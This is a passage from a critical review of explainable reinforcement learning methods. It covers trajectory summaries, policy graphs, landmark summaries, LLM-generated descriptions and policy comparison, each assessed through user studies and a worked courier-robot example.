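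The number of examples had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.03). But participants who had seen the car merge ahead of another car, and never behind one, tended to assume that it always merged ahead. They did worse on the missing strategy than people who had seen neither. Huang and colleagues therefore changed the algorithm to cover every driving strategy as well, and tested the new version on another 53 people. Examples chosen with both the viewer model and the coverage rule were now significantly better than random ones (p = 0.049), while random examples that covered every strategy were not (p = 0.159).

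The advantage of the combined method is barely significant, and might not remain so after correction for the number of comparisons. The need for coverage is also evidence against the viewer model, because someone who inferred a trade-off between safety and speed would know that the car sometimes has to merge behind without seeing it do so. Huang and colleagues suspect that people partly learn the policy directly, as an imitating viewer does.

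### When a summary suits the wrong viewer

Lage and colleagues tested how well one type of viewer can use a summary designed for another. They ran simulations with a grid of coloured tiles, a small Pac-Man board and an HIV treatment simulator. In most cases, a computer viewer reconstructed the policy much better from a summary designed for the inference method it used. In Pac-Man, however, the IRL viewer did about equally well with either summary.

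The researchers then showed each of 147 people one summary and asked them to predict the agent's action in nine new states. In the HIV task, people saw bar charts of six blood values and chose among four treatments with disguised names. In the grid task, they predicted an agent that responded only to the colours of the tiles. The table gives the share of correct predictions for the computer viewers and for people.

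| Task | Summary built for | Imitating computer viewer | IRL computer viewer | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | imitation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| HIV | IRL | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Grid | imitation | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Grid | IRL | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Random guessing would score 0.25 in the HIV task and 0.20 in the grid task. In the HIV task, participants did significantly better with the summary built for imitation. 78% said they had looked for similar cases, and only one participant described anything like inferring a goal. In the grid task, the choice of summary made no difference. 27% of participants described IRL-like reasoning, 15% described imitation, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. Those who reasoned about the agent's goals got 0.66 of their predictions right, compared with 0.27 for those who described imitation.

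The researchers picked summaries and test states on which a mismatch made the computer viewers' predictions much worse, so matching had a good chance of showing an effect. Even so, matching helped people in only one of the two tasks. One reason may be that people don't use the features that the model assumes. Some participants thought the agent in the grid was heading for the middle of the screen, although the instructions said that only colours mattered. A viewer model can therefore mispredict people's conclusions even when it describes the right kind of reasoning.

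### Taking the agent off its usual path

A viewer model can select only from recorded clips, and the courier's ordinary runs never pass through W. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) steer the agent into unfamiliar states to help viewers predict its behaviour after a distribution shift, a change that brings the agent into different states from those it met in training.

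The method runs the agent normally and pauses at a random moment. A second policy, the exploration policy, then takes over for a fixed number of steps and moves the agent somewhere unusual. The agent takes back control, and the viewer watches what it does. In the courier example, the exploration policy could choose Short at S and hand back control in W, where the robot would drive Slow.

The exploration policy uses only actions available to the agent, so every state it finds can occur, at least in the training environment. Placing the agent directly in randomly chosen states would be simpler, but some of those states might be impossible to reach. Ideally, the policy would find the states in which the agent will start when people use it. These are not known in advance, so the default is to cover all reachable states evenly. A user who expects certain conditions can make the policy favour them.

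This works best if only the agent's starting position changes. It can also help if, say, one slippery tile pushes the agent into an unfamiliar part of the room, because the viewer may have seen how it behaves there. It is unlikely to help if every tile becomes slippery, since the same state and action would then lead somewhere else.

For their user study, Frost and colleagues trained an agent in a grid with four connected rooms. The agent usually reached the goal from the room where it had trained but usually failed from one unfamiliar room. Participants watched ten clips of the agent and then predicted how it would behave from the unfamiliar room. One group watched random clips, another watched clips of critical states, and a third watched clips that followed a detour by the exploration policy. Only the last group saw the agent in the unfamiliar room. Frost and colleagues hand-coded the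 exploration policy to cover the rooms evenly, which would be much harder to do in a complex environment.

In one task, people had to pick the agent's real behaviour from three videos. They were right 4% of the time after watching random clips, 15% after critical states and 36% after the detours, with ten people in each group. The improvement was statistically significant, but 36% is close to the 33% expected from guessing. In the other task, people predicted whether the agent would succeed from various rooms. Their accuracy was 63%, 64% and 69%, in the same order, with no significant difference.

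The first two groups did far worse than chance in the video task, probably because they had seen the agent succeed and one of the false videos always showed success. The detours seem to have corrected the expectation of success without teaching people much about how the agent fails. The result is modest, given that these participants had already watched the agent in the room they were asked about. Frost and colleagues noticed that many people assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

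### Adapting the examples to the learner

A viewer who already expects the courier to drive Slow in W learns little from seeing it do so. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024) therefore question the viewer before choosing the examples. Their method, Personalized Policy Summarization (*PPS*), starts with a list of policies the viewer might attribute to the robot, including the true one, and keeps an estimate of how strongly the viewer believes in each.

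The questions ask what the robot will do in a given state. The algorithm picks the states whose answers should best reveal which candidate the person has in mind. After each quiz, it moves its estimate towards the candidate that best fits the answers. It then selects the clip that should most increase belief in the robot's true policy. To allow for misunderstandings, it predicts the effect of a clip e on the belief b in a policy π as

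b(π | e) = p · P(π | e) + (1 − p) · b(π),

where P(π | e) is the belief after a perfect Bayesian update and p is the probability that the person understands the clip. This probability starts at 0.5 and then equals the share of quiz questions that the person has answered correctly.

Suppose the candidates for the courier are a careful robot, which drives Slow in W, and a hasty one, which drives Fast there. They behave alike elsewhere, and PPS initially sets the belief in each to 0.5. The user predicts Fast in W and Long at S. With the settings used in the experiments, the estimated belief in the careful robot falls to 0.33. One of the two predictions was right, so p stays at 0.5. A clip of the robot driving Slow in W should raise the belief to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.67. PPS shows this clip rather than one from S, which would leave the belief at 0.33 because both candidates choose Long there.

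The estimate of p is questionable because it treats a wrong expectation as difficulty in learning. If a user gets every question wrong, p falls to zero and the formula predicts that no clip will change the user's mind. But the user may learn quickly and have only expected the robot to behave differently.

Qian and colleagues first tested whether PPS could identify what people believed. They told 33 online participants the robot's goals in words and then gave them three quizzes of four questions each. In a rescue task with 24 candidate policies, PPS identified the described policy for 12 people and a nearly identical one for seven more. In a navigation task with 32 candidates, it identified the described policy for only two people and a nearly identical one for 12. This was partly because the description hadn't given everyone the intended belief. On average, participants' answers matched that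 belief on only six of the 12 navigation questions.

The main experiment compared personalised with standard examples for 30 students, 15 in each group. Everyone first learned one robot policy from the same six clips. They were then told that a software update might have changed the robot, and saw six clips of the new policy. Both groups took the quizzes, but only the personalised group's answers influenced which clips it saw. Afterwards, the students put the robot's objectives in order and removed false ones. The personalised group scored 86% in the navigation task, against 71% for the standard group, and 88% against 77% in the rescue task. It was also better at predicting single actions.

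These differences are encouraging, but the groups were small and the researchers report no significance test. PPS also needs a list of candidates that includes one close to what the user believes. Making such a list was feasible for robots with a handful of doors or errands, but would be difficult for a self-driving car.

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) used another method from teaching, in which learners find and correct mistakes. Participants learned about a taxi that delivers packages and a robot that can ride a skateboard, both on small grids. They all saw the same correct demonstrations, with practice tests in between. In these tests, one group predicted the robot's path, a second also explained its prediction, and a third saw a wrong path, explained the error and gave the correct path. The wrong paths were based on common mistakes in an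 earlier study, such as sending the taxi through mud when a detour would incur a smaller total penalty.

Of the 39 participants, 30 returned for another test 24 to 36 hours later. The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses about performance, understanding and effort. The two groups that gave explanations improved slightly between the immediate and the delayed test, while the control group got worse, but these differences were not significant. Narayan nevertheless concludes that the exercises improve retention. The data are insufficient to show this, especially since only eight of the 13 people who had explained their own predictions came back.

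Narayan also classified 363 of the written explanations. Most referred to the costs and benefits of features on the grid, and 15 of the 25 people who wrote explanations mainly reasoned in this way. These people generally predicted the robot better than those who copied earlier examples or restated the task. Narayan takes this as support for IRL viewer models, but people who already understood the robot may have found it easier to write about its costs. The result agrees with what Lage and colleagues found in their grid task, but most people in their HIV task reasoned by similarity. People may look for rewards when they can see plausible ones on the grid, and rely on similar cases when they have only unfamiliar bar charts.

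### Which experiences shaped the agent

Trajectories can also help explain how the agent came to behave as it does. In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) group the training trajectories into clusters, train new policies with one cluster missing and see which omission changes a decision. In a reproducibility study, *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) only partly confirmed the main computational claims and could not support the claim about human participants. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) attribute decisions to shorter segments, since a long trajectory may contain several distinct behaviours. These methods explain the origin of a policy rather than its behaviour. If leaving out recordings of falls produced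 a courier that drives Fast in W, we would know that those recordings had made the original courier cautious, but not what it would do in a damp corridor.

*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) adapts the method to agents with several objectives, but uses new trajectories from the finished agent instead of its original training data. It trains one copy of the agent on all of these trajectories, and each other copy on all but one cluster of them. For a simulated running robot that weighted speed and energy saving equally, leaving out a cluster of short, slow hops raised the copy's speed return from 1,781 to 2,387 and lowered its energy return from 2,129 to 1,813. The original agent's speed return was 1,975, so even the copy trained on every cluster did not fully reproduce its behaviour.

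## Summaries in graphs and in words

Someone who watches five clips of an agent still has to work out what the clips have in common. Other kinds of summary merge hundreds of recorded steps into a graph, a list of milestones or a written description. These summaries can cover more behaviour than anyone has time to watch, but merging discards detail, and readers can't easily tell what is missing.

### From trajectories to a graph

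In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) build an abstract policy graph. Each node is an abstract state, a group of states that the agent treats alike. Each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another under the agent's policy. The algorithm needs a policy with one fixed action per state, an estimate of each state's value, and a set of recorded transitions, which may come from training. Yes-or-no features describe the states.

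The algorithm discards every transition in which the recorded action differs from the one the finished policy would choose. It sorts the rest by action, so states with different actions never share a node. Within each group c, it then calculates how much each feature f matters to the value of the states:

I(f, c) = (q₀ − q₁) · √(p₀ p₁),

where q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of such states in the group. The algorithm splits the group with the largest importance score, ignoring the sign, and repeats this until no score exceeds a threshold. In the experiments, the threshold was the smallest gap between the best and second-best Q-values in any state. Finally, the algorithm counts transitions. If 30 of the 100 transitions from one group lead to another, the arrow between them gets a probability of 0.3.

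Suppose the courier's training recordings include ordinary runs and some in which it drove Slow in the wet corridor, W. Sorting by action gives three groups: S (Long), L1 and L2 (Forward), and W (Slow). Only the second group, which has two states, could split. L1 is worth 8, L2 is worth 9 and both occur equally often, so the feature "in the second half of the corridor" scores (8 − 9) × √(0.5 × 0.5) = −0.5. The threshold for splitting is 1, so L1 and L2 stay together as "dry corridor".

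In the finished graph, an arrow leads from S to the dry corridor. Half of the transitions from that node return to it, and half end the episode. W has an outgoing arrow but no incoming one, because the algorithm discarded the transitions in which the robot chose Short. The graph therefore shows how the robot drives on a wet floor and that it doesn't normally go there.

The graph also misrepresents the robot in some ways. Each next node depends only on the current one, so the graph doesn't record how long the robot has been in the dry corridor. The arrows give a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that the robot spends exactly two steps there, but it always spends exactly two. All endings share one node, so a fall in W looks the same as reaching the goal. Because the algorithm compares values instead of future actions, it can merge two states that share an action and a value even if the agent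 behaves quite differently afterwards.

Topin and Veloso tested the method on an invented manufacturing task, in which the agent makes an item out of other items. With 15 items, each present or absent, there are 32,768 states. Graphs built from 10% of the states identified which features mattered with over 93% accuracy, and graphs built from 80% reached 98.7%. The graphs predicted the agent's future actions consistently well when the results of actions were certain, but when chance was involved, the predictions became steadily less accurate the further ahead they went. The graphs stayed small even for tasks with a billion states. The conditions were favourable, since the features were exactly the facts the task depended on. The researchers did not test whether people could read the graphs.

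### Labels that people can understand

A node that is only a number tells the reader little. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, extend CAPS, a method from 2022 that labels the nodes in words. The user supplies short descriptions, such as "on the left slope" or "moving right quickly". CAPS records at most 500 steps of the agent's behaviour and groups the states with a decision tree. The tree learns to separate the real data from artificial points scattered evenly among them, so its boundaries enclose the regions where real data are dense. Cutting the tree at different heights gives more or fewer groups. CAPS chooses the height that minimises

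value error + average entropy + λ × number of groups.

The value error measures how badly the arrows predict the values of the groups. The entropy is low if the agent nearly always does the same thing within a group, and λ sets the penalty for large graphs. The published formula for the value error leaves out the immediate reward, so it would give an error even for an exact graph of the courier. S is worth 7, but the formula would predict 8, the value of L1, because it omits the negative reward for the step between them.

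CAPS includes a description in a node's label if the share of the group's states in which it holds exceeds a chosen threshold. It uses "or" to join descriptions that exclude each other, and "and" to join other descriptions if they are strongly correlated. An earlier method by Hayes and Shah required a description to hold in every state, and often produced no label. CAPS avoids this, but some of its labels are vague, such as one for a pole-balancing task that includes "cart is either moving left or right". The threshold can also hide exceptions. If nine of the ten states in a group have a dry floor and the threshold is 0.8, the label is "the floor is dry", even if the tenth state is the only dangerous one.

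Saulières describes graphs that instead group states that fit the same descriptions into one node. Every state in a node then fits its label, but the agent may behave differently from one state to another. If the user's only description were "in a corridor", L1, L2 and W would share a node, although the courier drives Forward in two of them and Slow in the third.

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) classifies policy graphs as surrogates, simpler models that imitate the agent. A graph can therefore be tested for fidelity, the share of the agent's actions that match those in the graph. Liu and colleagues measured this over about 2,000 steps in each of five small tasks. CAPS matched or exceeded the fidelity of Topin and Veloso's graphs and an older clustering method by Zahavy and colleagues in every task except a grid with a cliff, where Topin and Veloso's method could practically memorise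 the right action for each state. But a misleading label wouldn't lower fidelity, because CAPS adds the labels after forming the groups and they don't affect the predicted actions.

The researchers also tested the graphs on 163 online workers, using a game in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough momentum to climb out. Each worker saw a still image and picked the matching node. Once told the correct node, they predicted the agent's next action.

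| Graph | People | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

People without a graph presumably did so badly because they expected the car to accelerate towards the flag. CAPS clearly helped, although by less than the figures in the paper's abstract suggest (80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method). The two rival graphs had no verbal labels, so the study mainly shows that people need labels to find their place in a graph. Participants only had to look up one node, so the study doesn't show that they understood the whole strategy.

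In the extended version, each node also shows the expected number of remaining steps and the probability of failure. This would show the courier's risk of falling in W, which Topin and Veloso's single end node hides. The failure probability comes from a separate neural network trained on about 100,000 samples, far more data than the graph itself needs. In a second study, students explored these graphs and asked what would happen if the agent acted differently. Afterwards, 48% were more confident that they understood the car's behaviour and 18% were less confident. For a simpler grid task, the figures were 29% and 20%. The study had no comparison group. The abstract's claim that confidence rose for at least 68.2% of users does not match these results.

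### Milestones that every successful run passes

*TLdR* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020) reduces a policy to its landmarks, facts that become true at some point in every run that reaches the goal. In the paper's example, a digital assistant plans a journey to a flight and allows for delays and traffic. The full policy has many branches, but the summary lists only the stops they share: a station, the shuttle station, the airport, the gate and the plane. A taxi ride could be a landmark of one policy without being a landmark of the task, because there are other ways to reach the plane.

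The courier can reach its goal through either corridor, so the task has no landmarks between S and the goal. The courier's policy has two landmarks, L1 and then L2, which show the route it chose.

To find landmarks, the method needs a model of the environment and a table with the policy's action in every reachable state. It turns the table into a planning problem. For each state, it creates an artificial action that requires all the facts of that state and adds every new fact that the policy's action could bring about. In this problem, facts that become true stay true. A standard planning program then looks for facts that every plan requires. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that any fact found this way is a true landmark of the policy. The method can miss landmarks because it treats alternative outcomes of an action as if they all happened together. They also describe a larger version of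 the problem that reveals all of the landmarks.

The summaries are short. In a block-stacking puzzle with exploding blocks, the policies had about 105 reachable states and 8.8 landmarks on average, compared with 5.2 for the task itself. In a driving task where tyres can go flat, policies with nearly 4,000 reachable states had about six landmarks, and the task itself had none.

The proof gives readers a firmer guarantee than a fidelity score does, but only about successful runs. If a different courier takes the wet corridor, its only landmark on the way to the goal is W whether it drives Fast or Slow there, so the summary doesn't show that driving Fast makes a fall four times as likely. The summary also omits backup plans that only some runs need. When chance plays no part, every state on the way is a landmark and the method condenses nothing, as in the original courier's ordinary run.

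Sreedharan and colleagues asked 60 people to read about a policy for travel or parcel delivery and choose four of 13 facts as subgoals for a summary. Of the 164 choices by the 41 people who passed a comprehension check, 125 (76%) were landmarks. If people had chosen at random, 46% of choices would have been landmarks in the travel scenario and 38% in the delivery scenario. People evidently consider landmarks suitable for a summary, but the study did not test whether reading a summary made of landmarks helps anyone understand a policy.

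### Who does what, and in which order

A list of milestones is harder to write for a team because its members work at the same time. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises the behaviour of teams in which each agent follows its own policy and sees only its surroundings. The summary is a Hasse diagram. Each node contains a task and the agents that perform it, and arrows show which tasks come first.

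The algorithm goes through the tasks that each agent completed in one episode. It creates a node for each new task, or adds the agent to the existing node if another agent shares the task, and draws an arrow from the agent's previous task. It then deletes arrows that the remaining ones make redundant. Suppose one courier fetches a key and another moves a box. They then open a heavy door together, and the second courier delivers a parcel. Arrows lead from the key and the box to the door, and from the door to the parcel. No arrow connects the key and the box, because the couriers' separate records don't show which came first.

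The method also answers three types of question by simulating many episodes and building a diagram for each:

- **When do the couriers open the door?** An algorithm looks for the shortest logical formula that distinguishes the points at which they open it from all others. A template turns the formula into a sentence, such as "the key must be fetched and the box must be moved".
- **Why don't they open the door when only the key has been fetched?** The same procedure compares this situation with successful cases and finds what is missing, in this case moving the box.
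- **What do they do after opening the door?** The answer lists the tasks that come directly afterwards, here the delivery.

If the diagrams don't settle the order of two tasks, the answer uses "may" instead of "must". Even "must" only describes a regularity in the simulated episodes. If the second courier always moved the box first out of habit, the answer would be the same as if the box blocked the door.

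Boggess and colleagues prove that a diagram contains every task the agents completed in a single episode and keeps each agent's tasks in order. In the largest search-and-rescue test, with nine agents and seven tasks, a diagram had eight nodes, while a set of CAPS-style graphs, one per agent, had 534. But those graphs covered 100 episodes, and the same episodes produced 100 different diagrams. They suggest showing users the most frequent diagram, but this doesn't help if each diagram occurs only once. Answers can also become too vague to use. For a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the "when" explanation contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

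In the first of two studies, 20 people used both kinds of summary to answer questions about which robots did a task and in what order. They saw tables of assignments and lists of ordering rules for the three most frequent plans instead of the diagrams themselves. On average, they answered 4.25 of six questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the CAPS-style graphs, a significant difference. They rated the new summaries higher only for completeness.

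The separate graphs can mislead people about teamwork because they highlight each agent's most likely sequence on its own. For example, two couriers might each take the left corridor in 60 of 100 episodes, but both take it in the same episode only 20 times. A reader who combines their most likely routes would expect both to go left, which is uncommon.

In the second study, 21 people predicted the robots' behaviour from answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions. For all three types, they did significantly better with the new answers than with those from an adaptation of Hayes and Shah's method, and they rated the new answers higher on all seven scales. The older method gave people less information because it left out uncertain conditions and dependencies between agents.

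### Letting a language model write the summary

Boggess and colleagues' templates restrict the text to conditions that an algorithm has extracted. Admoni and colleagues give a large language model more freedom. Their method, SySLLM, runs the agent and uses hand-written rules to log each observation and action in words, along with rewards and episode numbers. One entry might record that the agent is facing a locked door with a key to its left, and that it moves forward. SySLLM then gives the model, GPT-4 Turbo in the experiments, the log and a description of the task, and prompts it for a concise summary of the agent's policy. If the log is too long, the model summarises it in parts and then summarises those summaries.

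Because the output varies, SySLLM generates several summaries and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It selects one at a moderate distance from the average, since the nearest summaries tend to be too general and the farthest too specific. This helps avoid selecting an unusual summary, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that appears in most of the summaries.

The summaries can describe patterns that a viewer might miss in a few clips. In a task where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door, one agent's summary described it as turning towards the nearest key or door. Another agent could see only a small area, and its summary described it as following the wall on its right and reacting only to nearby objects. In Crafter, a survival game, the agent reliably collected resources and made basic tools but struggled with more advanced achievements, according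 to one summary.

Six graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning watched two-minute videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries to compare with SySLLM's. Three of them judged each agent. On average, SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the experts' points, and the experts accepted 84% of SySLLM's points, with partial matches counting as half. For the agent that went straight for keys and doors, the summary covered only 69% of the experts' points, so the researchers' description of both scores as consistently above 80% is true of the averages but not of every agent. All three experts also rejected the statement that an agent in another task "frequently checks for walls".

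Acceptance by experts doesn't guarantee that an explanation is correct. One Crafter agent chose its actions at random. Its summary accurately described repeated failures, but attributed them to a lack of adaptation and learning from past mistakes, as if the agent had been trying to succeed. This summary received the highest precision score of the eight, 0.93. The experts had only seen a video, so they could judge whether a statement fitted the behaviour, but not whether it gave the right reason for it.

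Admoni and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 192. Each person watched a long video of an agent and compared SySLLM's summary with a video made by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and 75.5% preferred the text. In a second task, each person saw one type of summary and picked the agent it described from three short clips. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two types for any of the three agents, though people who read the text were significantly more confident about the short-sighted agent. The researchers conclude that people who read the text did equally well or better, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two types are equally good.

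Some participants seem to have trusted the text too much. In *SySLLM* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, one participant praised the summary for explaining why the agent turned at seemingly random corners, and another believed it had revealed "code that the agent is using". But the language model was given only a log of what happened, without access to the agent's network or Q-values, so any reason it gave was a guess.

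In the courier example, such a guess can go unnoticed. Given a log of ordinary runs, a language model might write that the robot takes the dry corridor and drives carefully on wet floors. The second claim is true, but nothing in the log supports it, and the model could write the same about a robot that drives Fast in W. A newer model than GPT-4 Turbo might make fewer unsupported claims, but it could not recover evidence that the log doesn't contain.

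Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, acknowledges that as explanations become more abstract and fluent, it becomes harder to check whether they reflect an agent's real behaviour. The 2025 paper suggests attaching a clip to each pattern in the text. A clip would help a reader check whether an agent follows the wall on its right, but not why it does so.

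## Comparing one policy with another

A buyer choosing between two self-driving cars could watch a summary of each, but the summaries may leave out the differences that matter. Suppose one courier robot drives Slow in the wet corridor W and another drives Fast there. Both choose Long at the junction S, so neither normally enters W, and HIGHLIGHTS produces the same clip for both. The same can happen with any two agents that act alike in the most important states.

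Separate summaries can also be hard to compare because they show different situations. If one video shows a frog crossing the road and the other shows a frog on the river, the viewer doesn't learn what either agent would have done in the other's situation. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir therefore present an algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, that builds a single summary from the states in which two agents would act differently.

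### Following two agents from the point where they part

DISAGREEMENTS runs one agent, the Leader, and checks in each state which action the second agent, the Disagreer, would choose. When the choices differ, the algorithm lets the Disagreer act alone for a few steps and records the states it reaches. It then returns the Disagreer to the point of disagreement and resumes the Leader's run. In the experiments, each summary had five clips, each with a disagreement in the middle.

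There are usually too many disagreements to show, so the algorithm ranks them. One score looks only at the state where the agents part. It measures how strongly each agent prefers its own action to the other's, based on its Q-values, and adds the two preferences. But the agents may part and meet again a few steps later with nothing gained or lost. A second score therefore compares the last states that they reach:

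importance = |V(last state of the Leader) − V(last state of the Disagreer)|,

where V is the sum of both agents' valuations of a state. The agents may value states on different scales, so the algorithm first divides each agent's Q-values by its largest absolute Q-value. To keep the summary diverse, it leaves out clips that start or end in the same state as another clip, clips that overlap too much, and clips in which the two agents share the second-to-last state.

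We can compare the original courier with a hurried one, which receives three times the penalty for every action and no penalty for a fall. The hurried courier chooses Short at S and Fast in W. If the original courier leads, the two diverge at S, and one step later the original is in L1 and the hurried one is in W.

| | Value of L1 | Value of W | L1, rescaled | W, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original courier | 8 | 6 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
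| Hurried courier | 4 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Sum | | | 1.46 | 1.38 |

The importance is only 0.08, although the couriers disagree about the whole route. Each prefers the place it has reached, and these preferences nearly cancel when the algorithm adds the valuations. The second score can therefore rank a disagreement low because the agents have different preferences. The first score avoids this by taking the size of each preference before adding them.

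The result also depends on which agent leads. The algorithm never compares the couriers' choices in W when the original courier leads, but when the hurried courier leads, it finds disagreements at S and in W. For the two couriers that both take Long, it finds no disagreements in either order, because it checks only the states that the Leader visits.

Amitai and Amir tested the summaries on 74 people, who had to pick the better of two Frogger agents. An expert agent averaged 110,000 points, one with limited vision averaged 55,000, and one with half the training averaged 50,000. Some participants watched a HIGHLIGHTS video of each agent. The others watched two DISAGREEMENTS videos, with each agent leading once, and picked the better agent significantly more often than the HIGHLIGHTS group for all three pairs (p < 0.001 for the pairs that included the expert, p = 0.018 for the other). People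 who saw HIGHLIGHTS seem to have thought the expert indecisive because of one clip in which it jumped around between logs. The result for the two weaker agents deserves less weight because their average scores differed by only 5,000 points over ten games each.

The advantage was less clear when neither agent was better overall. In a second study, 45 people compared highway drivers trained with different rewards and said which of two showed a given trait more strongly. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better for one of the two pairs (p = 0.014), mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one driver happened to show it only in the bottom lane. For the other pair, DISAGREEMENTS did worse on one question, though not significantly. Its clips showed a driver that tended to keep its distance on an empty lane, where it could drive fast and so looked less considerate. An unlucky choice of clips can evidently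 mislead viewers even when they see two agents together.

### Describing a policy by its exceptions

Someone who already knows one policy may only need to learn where another departs from it. The known policy is then a contrast policy. It could be what the user would do without the agent. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, compare complete descriptions, which give the agent's action in every state, with contrastive ones. For an agent's policy π and a contrast policy π_c, the contrastive description of a state s is

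π(s) if π(s) ≠ π_c(s), and "same as the contrast policy" otherwise.

If a user would drive like the original courier, except that they would go Fast in W, the contrastive description is "as you would, but Slow in W", which is shorter than a list of four actions.

A contrastive description is shorter than a direct one only if the exceptions form a simpler pattern than the policy itself, so a large overlap between two policies doesn't guarantee a short description. The contrast policy in the study belonged to a player named Alice, who moves up in one half of a maze and down in the other, and stays put if the way is blocked. A player who always tries to move up agrees with Alice in about half of the maze, but "always up" is much shorter than an account of where the two agree.

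The researchers presented both types of description as decision trees, which lead the reader through yes-or-no questions to an action or to "same as Alice". Small trees had four or five endpoints and large trees had nine or ten. After learning Alice's rule, 51 people used the trees to predict another player's moves. The table shows the results for the four combinations of sizes.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster | Rated easier | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree |
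|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No clear difference (p = 0.052) | Complete | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Small | No clear difference | No clear difference | 84% | 92% |
| Large | Large | Complete | No clear difference | 90% | 80% |

The contrastive tree did not do significantly better than the complete tree on any measure. It came closest when it was about half the complete tree's size, but it still saved no time, and its advantage in accuracy was not significant. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that keeping Alice's rule in mind takes extra effort. Forgetting the rule is an unlikely cause, because 98% of participants recalled it correctly halfway through.

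These results don't rule out contrastive descriptions for real agents. Participants had learned Alice's rule only minutes earlier, and drivers might find it easier to refer to their own habits. The largest complete tree had ten endpoints, and a self-driving car's policy would need far more. The study varied the size of the trees but didn't vary overlap separately. In each combination, one test question led to "same as Alice" and the other led directly to an action, so we don't know how well people would do with an agent that follows Alice nearly everywhere.

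### Showing people what their feedback changed

An agent's old policy is a natural contrast for its new one. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked whether people can tell if their own feedback has improved an agent. The agent moved around a small board, gaining or losing points for collecting coloured balls and losing points for entering lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched it and marked the actions they would have chosen instead. The system then switched to whichever ready-made policy best matched their corrections so far.

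The researchers told all participants that an update could make the agent worse. Three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board its members had just corrected, one on a random board, and one on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group was only told about the update and had to accept it. The analysis covered 280 people.

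The group that saw the largest difference was best at choosing the policy with the higher average score over 18 boards. When an update had lowered this average, this group chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the group that saw the corrected board again. The researchers conclude that showing the largest difference counteracts people's assumption that feedback always helps.

The low figure of 42.0% may have another cause, however, because a policy chosen to match people's corrections can do better on the corrected board and worse elsewhere. In the control group, 74% of updates raised the score on the corrected board, but only 65% raised the average. Some participants who kept a harmful update may therefore have correctly judged what they saw, without assuming anything about feedback. The significance tests also treat every choice as independent, although each person made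 several.

Participants who saw the largest difference ended up with better agents, scoring 9.77 on average compared with 8.11 in the control group. But those who again saw the corrected board felt they could see more clearly how their feedback had changed the agent. Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly, so asking users which display they liked would not have revealed which one helped them choose.

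The winning display has a practical problem, because finding the board with the largest difference in score requires data on how many points each outcome is worth to the user. A system with this data could calculate the average scores and reject harmful updates by itself. People often give feedback because nobody has managed to write down exactly what they want, and in that case the system would have to select the board another way.

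### The smallest change that reaches a target

The methods so far compare two existing policies. Deshmukh, Srivatsan R. and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, start with one policy and create the second. Their algorithm, COUNTERPOL, looks for the smallest change that would raise or lower the agent's average return to a chosen target. It minimises

|J(π) − R| + k · D(π₀ ‖ π),

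where J(π) is the average return of the new policy π and R is the target. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the new action probabilities differ from those of the original policy π₀, averaged over the states that the agent visits. The number k sets the price of moving away from the original.

Suppose a courier chooses between Long and Short at S with equal probability, and does the same with Slow and Fast in W. Its average return is 5.75, and we want to know how its policy would have to change to reach 6.25. Always driving Slow in W would raise the average only to 6.0, but choosing Long with a probability of 0.7 is enough. COUNTERPOL would therefore mainly change the choice at S, and we can infer that the courier loses most there.

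If k is large, the penalty can keep the policy from reaching a distant target. COUNTERPOL therefore replaces π₀ with the current policy after every few updates and measures the distance from there. This makes distant targets reachable, but the penalty now keeps each step small without penalising the total distance from the original policy, so the final policy is not guaranteed to be the closest one that reaches the target.

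The researchers also prove that, if the target is the highest possible return, the method is equivalent to a standard way of training agents in small steps. In that case, the explanation of how to improve an agent is a better-trained agent, and the user still has to find out how it differs from the old one.

In tests on three simple control tasks, COUNTERPOL came close to its target returns, mostly within a few per cent. Deshmukh and colleagues report that nearer targets take fewer updates, but their results include a clear exception. Lowering a pole-balancing agent's return from 368 to 250 took 1,340 rounds of updates, while lowering it from 368 to 50 took 108.

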